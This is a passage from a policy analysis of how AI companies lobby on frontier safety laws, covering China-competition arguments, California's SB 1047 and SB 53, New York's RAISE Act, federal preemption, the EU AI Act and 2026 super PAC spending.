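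The Chinese rules aim mostly at political control, however, and a company can satisfy the censors with a model that helps hackers. When the British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to write working attacks on software, its safeguards didn't stop it. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards that the testers had to switch off. The premise therefore looks roughly right on catastrophic risk, where Chinese developers do seem to carry a lighter burden, although they also work under American export controls on chips. Mahmood himself attributes China's weakness to capital, talent and semiconductors, and a disclosure law doesn't relieve any of those constraints.

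### What the lead is worth

The last premise is a comparison that no benchmark can settle. A safety rule does more harm than good on this argument only if:

(added chance of losing the lead) × (cost of losing it) > (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of the catastrophe)

If losing the lead would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe, a rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is still worth having as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than a tenth of a point. People who believe that AI will decide military power for a century will think losing the lead would do great harm, while people who expect the two countries to keep overtaking each other for years will think it would do little. Both sides still have to consider the probabilities, and the evidence so far suggests that a transparency law adds very little to the chance of losing.

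A more serious objection is that the danger will arrive anyway. If a Chinese lab releases a model with the same abilities eight months later, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, an American rule delays the danger by only eight months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute puts the lag for open models at four to seven months and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Such a short delay does limit what a rule about misuse can achieve. But eight months is useful time for repairing software, and the objection doesn't apply to accidents inside the leading lab, where the newest models are.

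Some safety rules also help protect the lead over China. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to explain how it guards its models' weights. Mahmood warns that a thief who copied the weights would get a model's full capabilities without paying to train it. A company that worries about China therefore has a reason to want its competitors to follow the same rule.

### Which companies the laws cover

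The start-up version is easier to test, because the laws state whom they cover.

| Law | Computing used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million spent on training the model |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million spent on training |
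| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |

SB 1047 would also have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The proposed FRONTIER Act uses the 10^26 threshold too.

Most start-ups fall far below that threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach it, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. In Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2025, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceeded the threshold, at 3.5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was below it, on a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3.1, which few people would consider a small project, used about one twenty-eighth of the threshold.

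Training runs have grown since, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly now exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds in SB 53. Microsoft and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold and fall under the heavier duties once they train a model above the computing threshold themselves. A developer above only the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about each model.

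A company can become very valuable before its revenue reaches $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), but its 2025 revenue was $105 million. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, it will pass $500 million in 2028. An American company with the same revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties until then.

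The start-up argument was much stronger against SB 1047. That bill had no revenue test, so it would have applied to a new company that spent $100 million on one model before it had any customers. The bill also worried people who publish their models' weights, since a developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded. Nancy Pelosi and several other House Democrats from California opposed it partly to protect open-source AI. Lobbyists who repeat the start-up argument against SB 53 are raising an objection that its drafters largely answered.

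Start-ups could still suffer indirectly. Most of them build on a large company's model, and they would pay more or wait longer if a rule raised that company's costs. Computing is also getting cheaper, so smaller companies will eventually cross the 10^26 threshold unless legislators raise it. The revenue threshold protects them better, provided it rises with inflation.

### Conflicting state laws and investment abroad

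Thierer's case is strongest on the number of laws, which can be a burden together even if each one is reasonable. He asks legislators to imagine an entrepreneur in a garage who faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". He also cites *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, an essay Dean Ball wrote before he worked at the White House and then at OpenAI. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by May 2025. CCIA later counted 1,134 for the year, of which 131 became law.

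Several Democratic governors have shared the worry. Colorado's Jared Polis said his state's AI law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and endorsed a federal moratorium. In 2025, Connecticut's Ned Lamont complained of "a patchwork quilt of regulations", though he signed his state's bill a year later.

These numbers cover AI laws in general. California's SB 53 was the only frontier safety law signed or in force when CCIA published its count in November 2025, so frontier safety laws made up at most one of the 131. The three frontier laws that now exist share a template, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will meet all three deadlines. Illinois's audit adds an expense, but it doesn't conflict with the other two states' laws, and a developer can do it once and use it everywhere.

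Thierer also argues for a moratorium on the grounds that existing law already covers AI harms, for example through rules on product defects and unfair practices. Those rules mostly let people act after an injury and don't require developers to look for catastrophic risks beforehand. A lawsuit is also little use if the disaster bankrupts the defendant.

He also cites as precedents Congress's 1998 ban on special taxes on internet access and its 2004 limits on regulating commercial human spaceflight. The spaceflight law counts against his argument, because it limited rules meant to protect paying passengers, who choose the risk. Regulators kept their power to protect people on the ground, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would, like those people, not have chosen the risk.

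The remaining argument is a fair case for one national rule, but it has no bearing on how strict that rule should be. A federal law that imposed the strictest state's duties would end the patchwork of state laws as thoroughly as a weak one, so a company's reaction to such a law shows whether the patchwork was its real complaint.

The investment version of the claim has the least evidence. Thierer's example is Europe, but the article he cites for Europe's decline dates from 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Older European rules may have contributed to the decline, but so may Europe's smaller capital markets. A company that moved its head office would still be subject to the American state laws unless it also gave up its customers in those states. Companies choose where to build data centres largely by the price and availability of electricity. A state that taxed or delayed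 data centres might well lose them, but it is hard to see why a duty to publish a safety framework would have that effect.

### How the argument travels

Technology companies argued that regulation would help China long before anyone proposed a frontier safety law. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which a photographer captured, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 CCIA published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills, and twelve former defence officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico traced all twelve to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Meta's American Edge made the same case in advertisements. The argument may still be true, but legislators should ask how it applies to the specific bill before them.

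To study how such ideas enter Congress, Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped short statements by theme and found three recurring claims: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it for the sake of American values. She calls the last "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia, for instance, asked senators to weigh security concerns "against preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area".

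Her best evidence is about how caveats get lost. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The study is less convincing on who influenced whom. Leach writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had presented it. But her example, Chris Coons, spoke at the first hearing, and her witness list puts Dally at the third. She also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but she lists only 8 of the 21 as purely industry figures. She gives examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how common each theme was. Blumenthal, whom she quotes dismissing a pause in AI development, later proposed licences for developers of advanced models. He and Coons may already have held these views.

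Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit arm, spread the China message on social media. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, Wired reported in spring 2026 that influencers were being paid to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress threatened jobs, privacy and national security. *СМИ узнали об оплаченной кампании среди блогеров США по очернению Китая* (Седова, 2026), in the Russian magazine Profil, gives the rate as up to $5,000 a video. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figure is better taken from Wired itself.

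*Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a later investigation by Model Republic, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Model Republic is linked to the watchdog group the Midas Project. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Most disclosed nothing, so the investigation inferred that they were paid for. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reports that some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China and that other posts attacked Anthropic.

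If the inference is right, paid accounts were telling viewers both that China's AI was a threat and that America should sell China the chips to build it. Different clients may have paid for the two messages, but followers who took them for personal opinions could not have known to discount them.

### When supporters of safety rules invoke China

Companies on the other side also cite China, mostly to argue for export controls. Export controls were among the stated purposes of Anthropic's first donation to Public First Action. Anthropic has also asked the industry, cloud providers and policymakers to respond jointly to distillation, and OpenAI has complained to Congress about the same practice.

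Keeping chips from Chinese labs would help Anthropic's business as well as American security. Anthropic sells access to expensive models, and Chinese labs have been among its cheapest competitors. According to OODA Loop, one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, cost about an eighth as much for some tasks. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips.

A company can consistently support both export controls and safety rules, because a longer lead over China gives American developers more time for safety work and a transparency law hardly shortens that lead. But a company that wants chip controls has reason to say that China is close behind, and saying so makes any rule that might cause delay look more dangerous. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is in line with independent estimates, so he doesn't seem to have exaggerated how close China is.

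### The charge that safety rules protect large firms

Opponents also say that the large labs want safety rules because the rules will keep rivals out. Their favourite example is Altman's suggestion to the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. A newcomer might have waited years for a licence that OpenAI would have had little trouble getting.

Safety rules can favour large developers even without a licensing requirement, because the fixed costs of compliance take a smaller share of a bigger company's revenue. A $10 million compliance team takes 2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, but 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. Large labs can also persuade legislators to write their existing practices into law, so that only their competitors have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks before SB 53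 made them compulsory.

This is the start-up argument from the other side, and the thresholds address both to the same extent. The exception is a company nearing the revenue threshold, which would take on all the heavier duties at once when it crosses. Legislators could ease that transition by phasing the duties in.

The pattern of support doesn't fit the charge well either. CCIA represents Google, Meta and Amazon, which are larger than any AI lab and could absorb the costs most easily, yet it opposed SB 53 unless amended. If the rules protected the biggest companies from competition, those companies would probably welcome them. Anthropic may expect an advantage over Google in particular, because it has built its reputation on safety, but that would be competition between two large companies.

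American AI was also concentrated before any of these laws existed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now hold all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's list, according to Huxiu, and the main reason is surely the price of computing. The charge would become much stronger if legislators required a licence, lowered the thresholds or accepted audits only from a few expensive firms. A reader can test it by checking first who a bill covers, and then whether the companies backing it have asked to change that coverage.

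## Judging whether lobbying changed a rule

A rule that changes after companies lobby against it may have changed for other reasons. Lobbyists have reason to claim credit for changes that would have happened anyway, and critics of the industry often believe them. Dated letters, successive drafts of the rule and officials' calendars are better evidence than either side's account.

### A method in four steps

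1. Record what each side asked for, with the date. Letters to legislative committees are the most useful source because they often name the clause a company wants removed.
2. Compare successive drafts clause by clause, and read the committee analyses that go with them. One 2024 amendment to California's SB 1047 took the words "in 2024" out of the definition of a covered model. It could look like a concession, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that the drafters had meant to delete this language in an earlier round.
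3. Date the contacts. A meeting in May can't explain a clause that disappeared in April.
4. Consider other causes, such as public opinion, a change of party control, the risk of a lawsuit or veto, and what other governments have just done.

A match between a company's request and the final text is where the inquiry starts. The legislator may have agreed with the company already, or ten other groups may have asked for the same thing. Companies also tend to ask for what they think they can get, which makes their requests look more successful than they are. How much a match is worth depends on how likely it was without the lobbying:

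weight of a match = (chance of the match if the request had influence) ÷ (chance of the match if it had none)

Suppose a company asks legislators to drop an unpopular clause that they would have dropped half the time anyway. Even if lobbying always worked, a match between the request and the law would be only twice as likely with influence as without it. An unusual number that appears first in a company's letter and then in the law is stronger evidence. If legislators would have picked that number one time in twenty on their own, the match could be up to 20 times as likely with influence as without it. These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down shows how much an accusation of influence depends on them.

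In the cases below, the evidence that lobbying changed a rule is strong if the decision-maker acknowledged responding to a lobbying request, or if distinctive wording and dates both link the change to the request. It is moderate if the text and dates fit but another cause would explain the change about as well, and weak if only the outcome matches. Influence can also leave no trace in the drafts, because legislators may omit a clause they expect companies to fight.

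### SB 1047's amendments

Anthropic's requests for changes to the first California bill are unusually well documented. On July 23, 2024, the company sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a detailed list of changes and said it would support the bill only if all of them were incorporated (Anthropic, 2024). The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, described the amendments item by item in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

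| Anthropic's request | The amended bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished, but an existing state agency took over its main duties |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Removed |
| Let the quality of a company's safety plan count when a court judges whether it took reasonable care | Added |
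| Have companies publish their safety plans instead of filing them with the new regulator | Publication added, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10% of the original model's cost if that is more, on retraining a model | Exemption below $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of cloud companies | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |

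In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which is a fair summary of the table. The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks but wasn't certain. Some changes went against Anthropic's wishes. It complained, for example, that the state agency could now issue binding rules for auditors, where the old version had provided only for guidance.

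The amended bill was weaker than Anthropic had asked for on one point. The company was willing to let the state penalise a developer that published no safety plan or lied about its plan, even if nobody had been hurt. By Calvin's account, the amended bill allowed civil penalties against developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. Anthropic's letter can't explain this extra concession, so other critics probably had some influence too.

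State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. In a statement quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he added that he had not made every requested change. The evidence that industry changed SB 1047 is strong because Wiener gave up parts of his own bill and the timing fits the lobbying, although a politician who wants votes has reason to look accommodating. The evidence that Anthropic caused any particular change is moderate because others wanted several of the same changes.

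The perjury clause is a good example. The start-up investor Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". As Brookings explains, this was misleading, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. Wiener made the same point, then removed the clause. He may have given in to a bad argument, or he may have decided the clause wasn't worth the trouble because existing law already covered false documents submitted to public agencies.

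Accusations about an earlier round of amendments had less evidence to support them. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi blamed "a bunch of industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims" for a narrower definition of the models the bill covered. That may be right, but the only evidence in the passage is that the lobbying came before the change.

### The veto and SB 53

The amended bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had opposed it.

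Newsom gave other reasons for the veto. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security", and that the bill didn't account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The first objection supports a broader law, which the bill's corporate opponents weren't seeking. The second is closer to the industry's usual position that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

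In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), before making any objection to the bill, Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This suggests that the industry's importance to the state weighed on him, which could have happened without any lobbying meetings. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, wrote only that the veto came "amid" resistance from Silicon Valley, and the public evidence supports little more than that.

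Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, had also urged a veto in a letter. Companies lobby members of Congress too, so the letter may not have been a separate cause. If companies persuaded Lofgren's group and the group persuaded Newsom, the industry influenced the veto through the letter. The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is moderate.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It resembles what Anthropic had proposed fourteen months earlier in that companies decide what goes into their safety frameworks and the state mostly enforces publication and honesty. The 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents deserves attention because it matches a specific figure that Anthropic requested in 2024 and the legislature refused.

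There are other explanations. Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Newsom had vetoed the last bill, so Wiener needed one the governor would sign. SB 53 also left out what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, a provision making developers share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. If Anthropic had dictated the law, it would presumably have kept that provision, unless it had proposed liability only to make the rest of its list look balanced.

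The evidence that industry influenced SB 53 is strong for the audit requirement, which the legislature dropped to meet opponents' concerns, and moderate for the law's overall design. The audit evidence doesn't implicate Anthropic, whose letter to Newsom had named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation flexible.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI bills up to June 2026, found that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Lobbying would produce this pattern, but so would legislators who knew little about the technology and copied the only safety practices anyone had tried.

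### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December. New York governors often sign a bill as passed on the understanding that the legislature will amend it soon afterwards, and the changes Hochul negotiated appeared in a 2026 amendment. Comparing the bill as passed with the bill as signed would therefore miss those changes.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After the agreed amendment |
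|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Supervision | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Tech companies and their trade groups had opposed the bill. They didn't get a veto, but they got its strongest duty removed and its maximum fines cut by nine-tenths. The act also lost an audit requirement. However, New York kept its short reporting deadline instead of copying California's longer one, and it added an office that companies had no obvious reason to want.

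Two events between June and December could also explain the amendment. California enacted SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a ready-made text and a reason to avoid conflicting rules. On December 11, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a milder law that matched California's would be safer to defend. Hochul signed about a week later. Leading the Future had also threatened the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, but he wasn't the one demanding changes.

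The evidence that lobbying caused the changes is moderate. It would be much stronger with a letter showing that a trade group asked Hochul to adopt California's wording before she proposed it to the legislature.

### Federal preemption

Large technology companies wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. The proposal first came to a vote in the summer of 2025, as Senator Ted Cruz's ten-year moratorium in the budget bill. Quinlan reports that state attorneys general objected and that more than 260 state legislators called the plan "reckless". The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

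Not all of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium had decided that states should regulate AI. Cruz, who supported preemption, had been negotiating a shorter moratorium with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. When she abandoned the compromise, the measure had no chance of passing, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and it was defeated with 99 votes against it. That outcome is weak evidence of the company's influence, because many governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups also opposed the measure. The same caution should apply when a company on the other side wins.

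Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights advocate, told Quinlan that the companies' growing lobbying budgets showed how much they wanted preemption. The budgets do show that, but the attempt failed, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 gave the companies part of what Congress had refused, although it couldn't cancel a state law. In November, Trump had justified the plan with two arguments that the industry also uses, the patchwork of 50 state regimes and the danger that China would "easily catch us". He had also complained that states were putting "DEI ideology" into AI models, a political theme of his own that was not on any trade group's list of requests. Advisers with ties to AI investors worked in his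 White House. The evidence that industry influenced the order is moderate, since Trump had his own reasons and the advisers may have shared them.

The order did not deter most states. Six months later they were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update reports that states would have lost the power to regulate AI development but kept general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their zoning powers over data centres. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the plan's urgency and warned that an "overly restrictive approach" might bring legal challenges.

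The House draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June offered the industry less, and at a price:

- The preemption would have lasted three years instead of ten, and states could still have regulated how people use models.
- Besides the three frontier safety laws, it would have displaced a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that the first burdens start-ups as well as large labs. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced the second.
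- Large developers would have faced audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards, as Roll Call reports.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. The companies that wanted preemption with few duties clearly did not write it. They may still have put preemption on the agenda, and Trahan may have accepted it in exchange for Republican votes for audits. The evidence for this is moderate.

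The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, kept both the safety duties and a bar on separate state requirements. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19 Trahan switched to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

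Safety groups had wanted that change since June, when Americans for Responsible Innovation ran its advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts. Trahan did not adopt it until sixteen days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). She no longer needed a Republican majority to bring her bill to a vote. Party control explains the timing better than the advertisements do, so the evidence that safety groups caused the switch is weak to moderate.

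### The European Union's AI Act

Companies started lobbying on the EU's rules for general-purpose models before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, OpenAI met Commission officials and later sent them a paper arguing that, by itself, "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. TIME magazine obtained the OpenAI documents and reported in June 2023 that the European Parliament's version no longer included earlier wording that could have treated all general-purpose models as high-risk.

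Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The count shows who had access, but not whether the meetings changed what officials did.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final deal in December kept binding duties for all of them and added heavier ones for the most powerful models. It also exempted many openly released models from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral.

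The companies avoided the high-risk label but were still regulated. There is moderate evidence that they influenced the rules. The documents show what OpenAI asked for and when, but many lawyers and governments also doubted that a chatbot belonged in the same category as software for screening job applicants. France and Germany also had their own reasons to protect national AI companies.

The Commission then organised the drafting of a code of practice that explains how to comply with these duties. Independent experts wrote it and held separate workshops with model developers. The workshops gave the companies privileged access to the drafters, but Meta disliked the finished code and refused to sign it.

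The sequence of events is clearer for the high-risk rules. On July 3, 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The next day, a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. The general-purpose duties took effect in August as planned, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, by up to sixteen months for the first group of systems.

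Companies got a shorter delay than they had asked for, and on only one of the two sets of rules. The Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards that companies needed in order to comply, and those standards were in fact late. Several member governments had also asked for more time, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The evidence for industry influence is moderate, and it would be stronger if the standards had been finished on time.

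The delay is a poor example of a weakened AI safety rule because the duties on catastrophic risk are in the general-purpose AI rules, which the chief executives failed to stop.

### What companies tell regulators

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider written comments before adopting it. Anyone can comment, but companies know more about their own technology than regulators do. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

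Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 comments on 40 AI dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information) from ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and dropped mass mailings and anything under two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 documents they had marked up by hand.

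Longer comments cite more, so the researchers adjusted for length:

ln(expected citations) = commenter type + 1.26 × ln(words) + organisation effect + docket effect

Under this model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. The organisation and docket effects keep one prolific commenter, or one unusually technical docket, from distorting the comparison. For a comment of typical length, the results work out as follows:

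| Commenter | Expected citations | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.32 times |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 times |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other kind of organisation in comments of equal length. They mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Tran and colleagues point out that it also conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

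Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. A company can send a short letter full of assertions and leave its association to make the legal case. But associations cited sources no more often than universities or civil society groups did.

Adjusting for length also removes part of what Wagner was worried about. If a company overwhelms an agency with a 200-page submission, the model compares it with other long submissions, so the effect of its volume doesn't show up in the result. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. And citations aren't the only information that matters, since an engineer's uncited description of how a lab tests its models might persuade a regulator more than twenty references.

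Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations, from universities to trade groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. That figure is based on only 117 citations.

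The study measures the comments regulators received and can't show how regulators used them. Many of the 40 dockets never led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments.

### Does money buy policy?

Political scientists have tested this on hundreds of other issues, and their answers conflict.

The best-known sceptical result comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington. They chose the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they were working on, so the list included obscure issues as well as famous ones. The side with more money was hardly more likely to win. Policy hadn't changed on most of the issues after four years, and people defending the existing rules had the advantage.

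One reason is that rich groups often fight each other, or share a side with poor ones, so money partly cancels out. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, which wealthy interests may have won. If a company spends heavily to keep a favourable rule and succeeds, no policy change is recorded.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other groups wanted.

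Earlier studies of rulemaking, which Tran and colleagues review, found little evidence of such an advantage. A newer study by Alexander Love covers 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, probably to protect the rule in court. A trade association cited in a final rule may therefore have failed to change it.

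The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Baumgartner and his colleagues asked whether a whole policy changed, usually in Congress and often with organised groups on both sides. Yackee and Yackee looked at adjustments to rules that an agency had already decided to write, when few people outside the affected industry may be paying attention. Businesses could fail to stop a rule but still get many of the details they wanted.

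The AI cases mostly fit that explanation. The ten-year moratorium set off a public fight over a large change, and the side defending existing state laws won. Companies had more success changing the wording of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act after each bill had strong support. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 fits less well, although it also preserved the status quo, in which California had no frontier safety law.

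Yackee and Yackee's result, like any match between requests and outcomes, does not show that the requests caused the outcomes. The study covers many rules, so coincidence is unlikely. But the same pattern would appear if an agency simply agreed with businesses, or if businesses knew the agency well enough to ask for changes it was already inclined to make.

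## Judging what election spending bought

Election money can influence policy by changing who wins. It can also sway people already in office, who may fear that a super PAC will spend against them or hope for its support.

Showing that money changed who won a race requires an estimate of how the race would have gone without it. Polls and ratings from before the advertisements help, as does the final margin, because an ad campaign that moves two voters in a hundred can decide a close race but not one with a gap of twenty points. Election spending can also influence legislators through fear of opposition or hope of support. The evidence for this is a member dropping a bill, changing a vote or softening a clause after a threat or a promise, when no other pressure explains the change as well. A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, since it could lose most of its races and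 still scare legislators, or win nearly all of them and change nothing because its candidates already agreed with it and were going to win anyway.

### How much the AI groups spent

By November 6, 2026, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterms, according to Gage, who used the news site Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. These sums are independent expenditures, which groups make for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

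Other totals appear below. The earliest is from Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), and the next is from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). The August figure is from Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), and the October figure is from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The election-day total is from *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) by the technology writer Molly White, who runs a separate tracker.

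| Counted up to | Spent | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | More than $54 million | 17 committees, from election, tax and other public records |
| June 26 | More than $50 million | Transformer's tracker: $22 million on the industry's side, nearly $28 million on the safety side |
| Mid-August | $55.5 million | Federal races, White's tracker |
| Late October | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First only, primaries only |
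| November 3 | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats, White's tracker |
| November 6 | $72.3 million | Transformer's tracker |

Dates and coverage explain most of the differences between the totals, but not the last one, because the older of the two November totals is larger. That gap probably comes from the count of industry spending. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, put Leading the Future's spending at $24.7 million in July. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), bringing its total to about $34.7 million. Subtracting Transformer's $44.4 million for the safety side from White's $79 million leaves $34.6 million, nearly the same amount. This could be a coincidence, since the two trackers may not count the same committees, but it suggests that the $27.9 million figure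 for the industry is several million too low. The safety side spent more than the industry using either figure.

The $250 million figure in many headlines includes $170.5 million from cryptocurrency groups. None of the November totals includes data from the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by December 3. Those reports should contain more new information about late donors than about late spending, because super PACs had to report most of that spending immediately.

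### The New York primary

By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against one candidate, Alex Bores, or 42% of their primary spending.

Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature and was Leading the Future's first target. He was running for an open House seat in Manhattan that Democrats were sure to keep. AI policy was openly part of the campaign, with an early advertisement arguing that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026).

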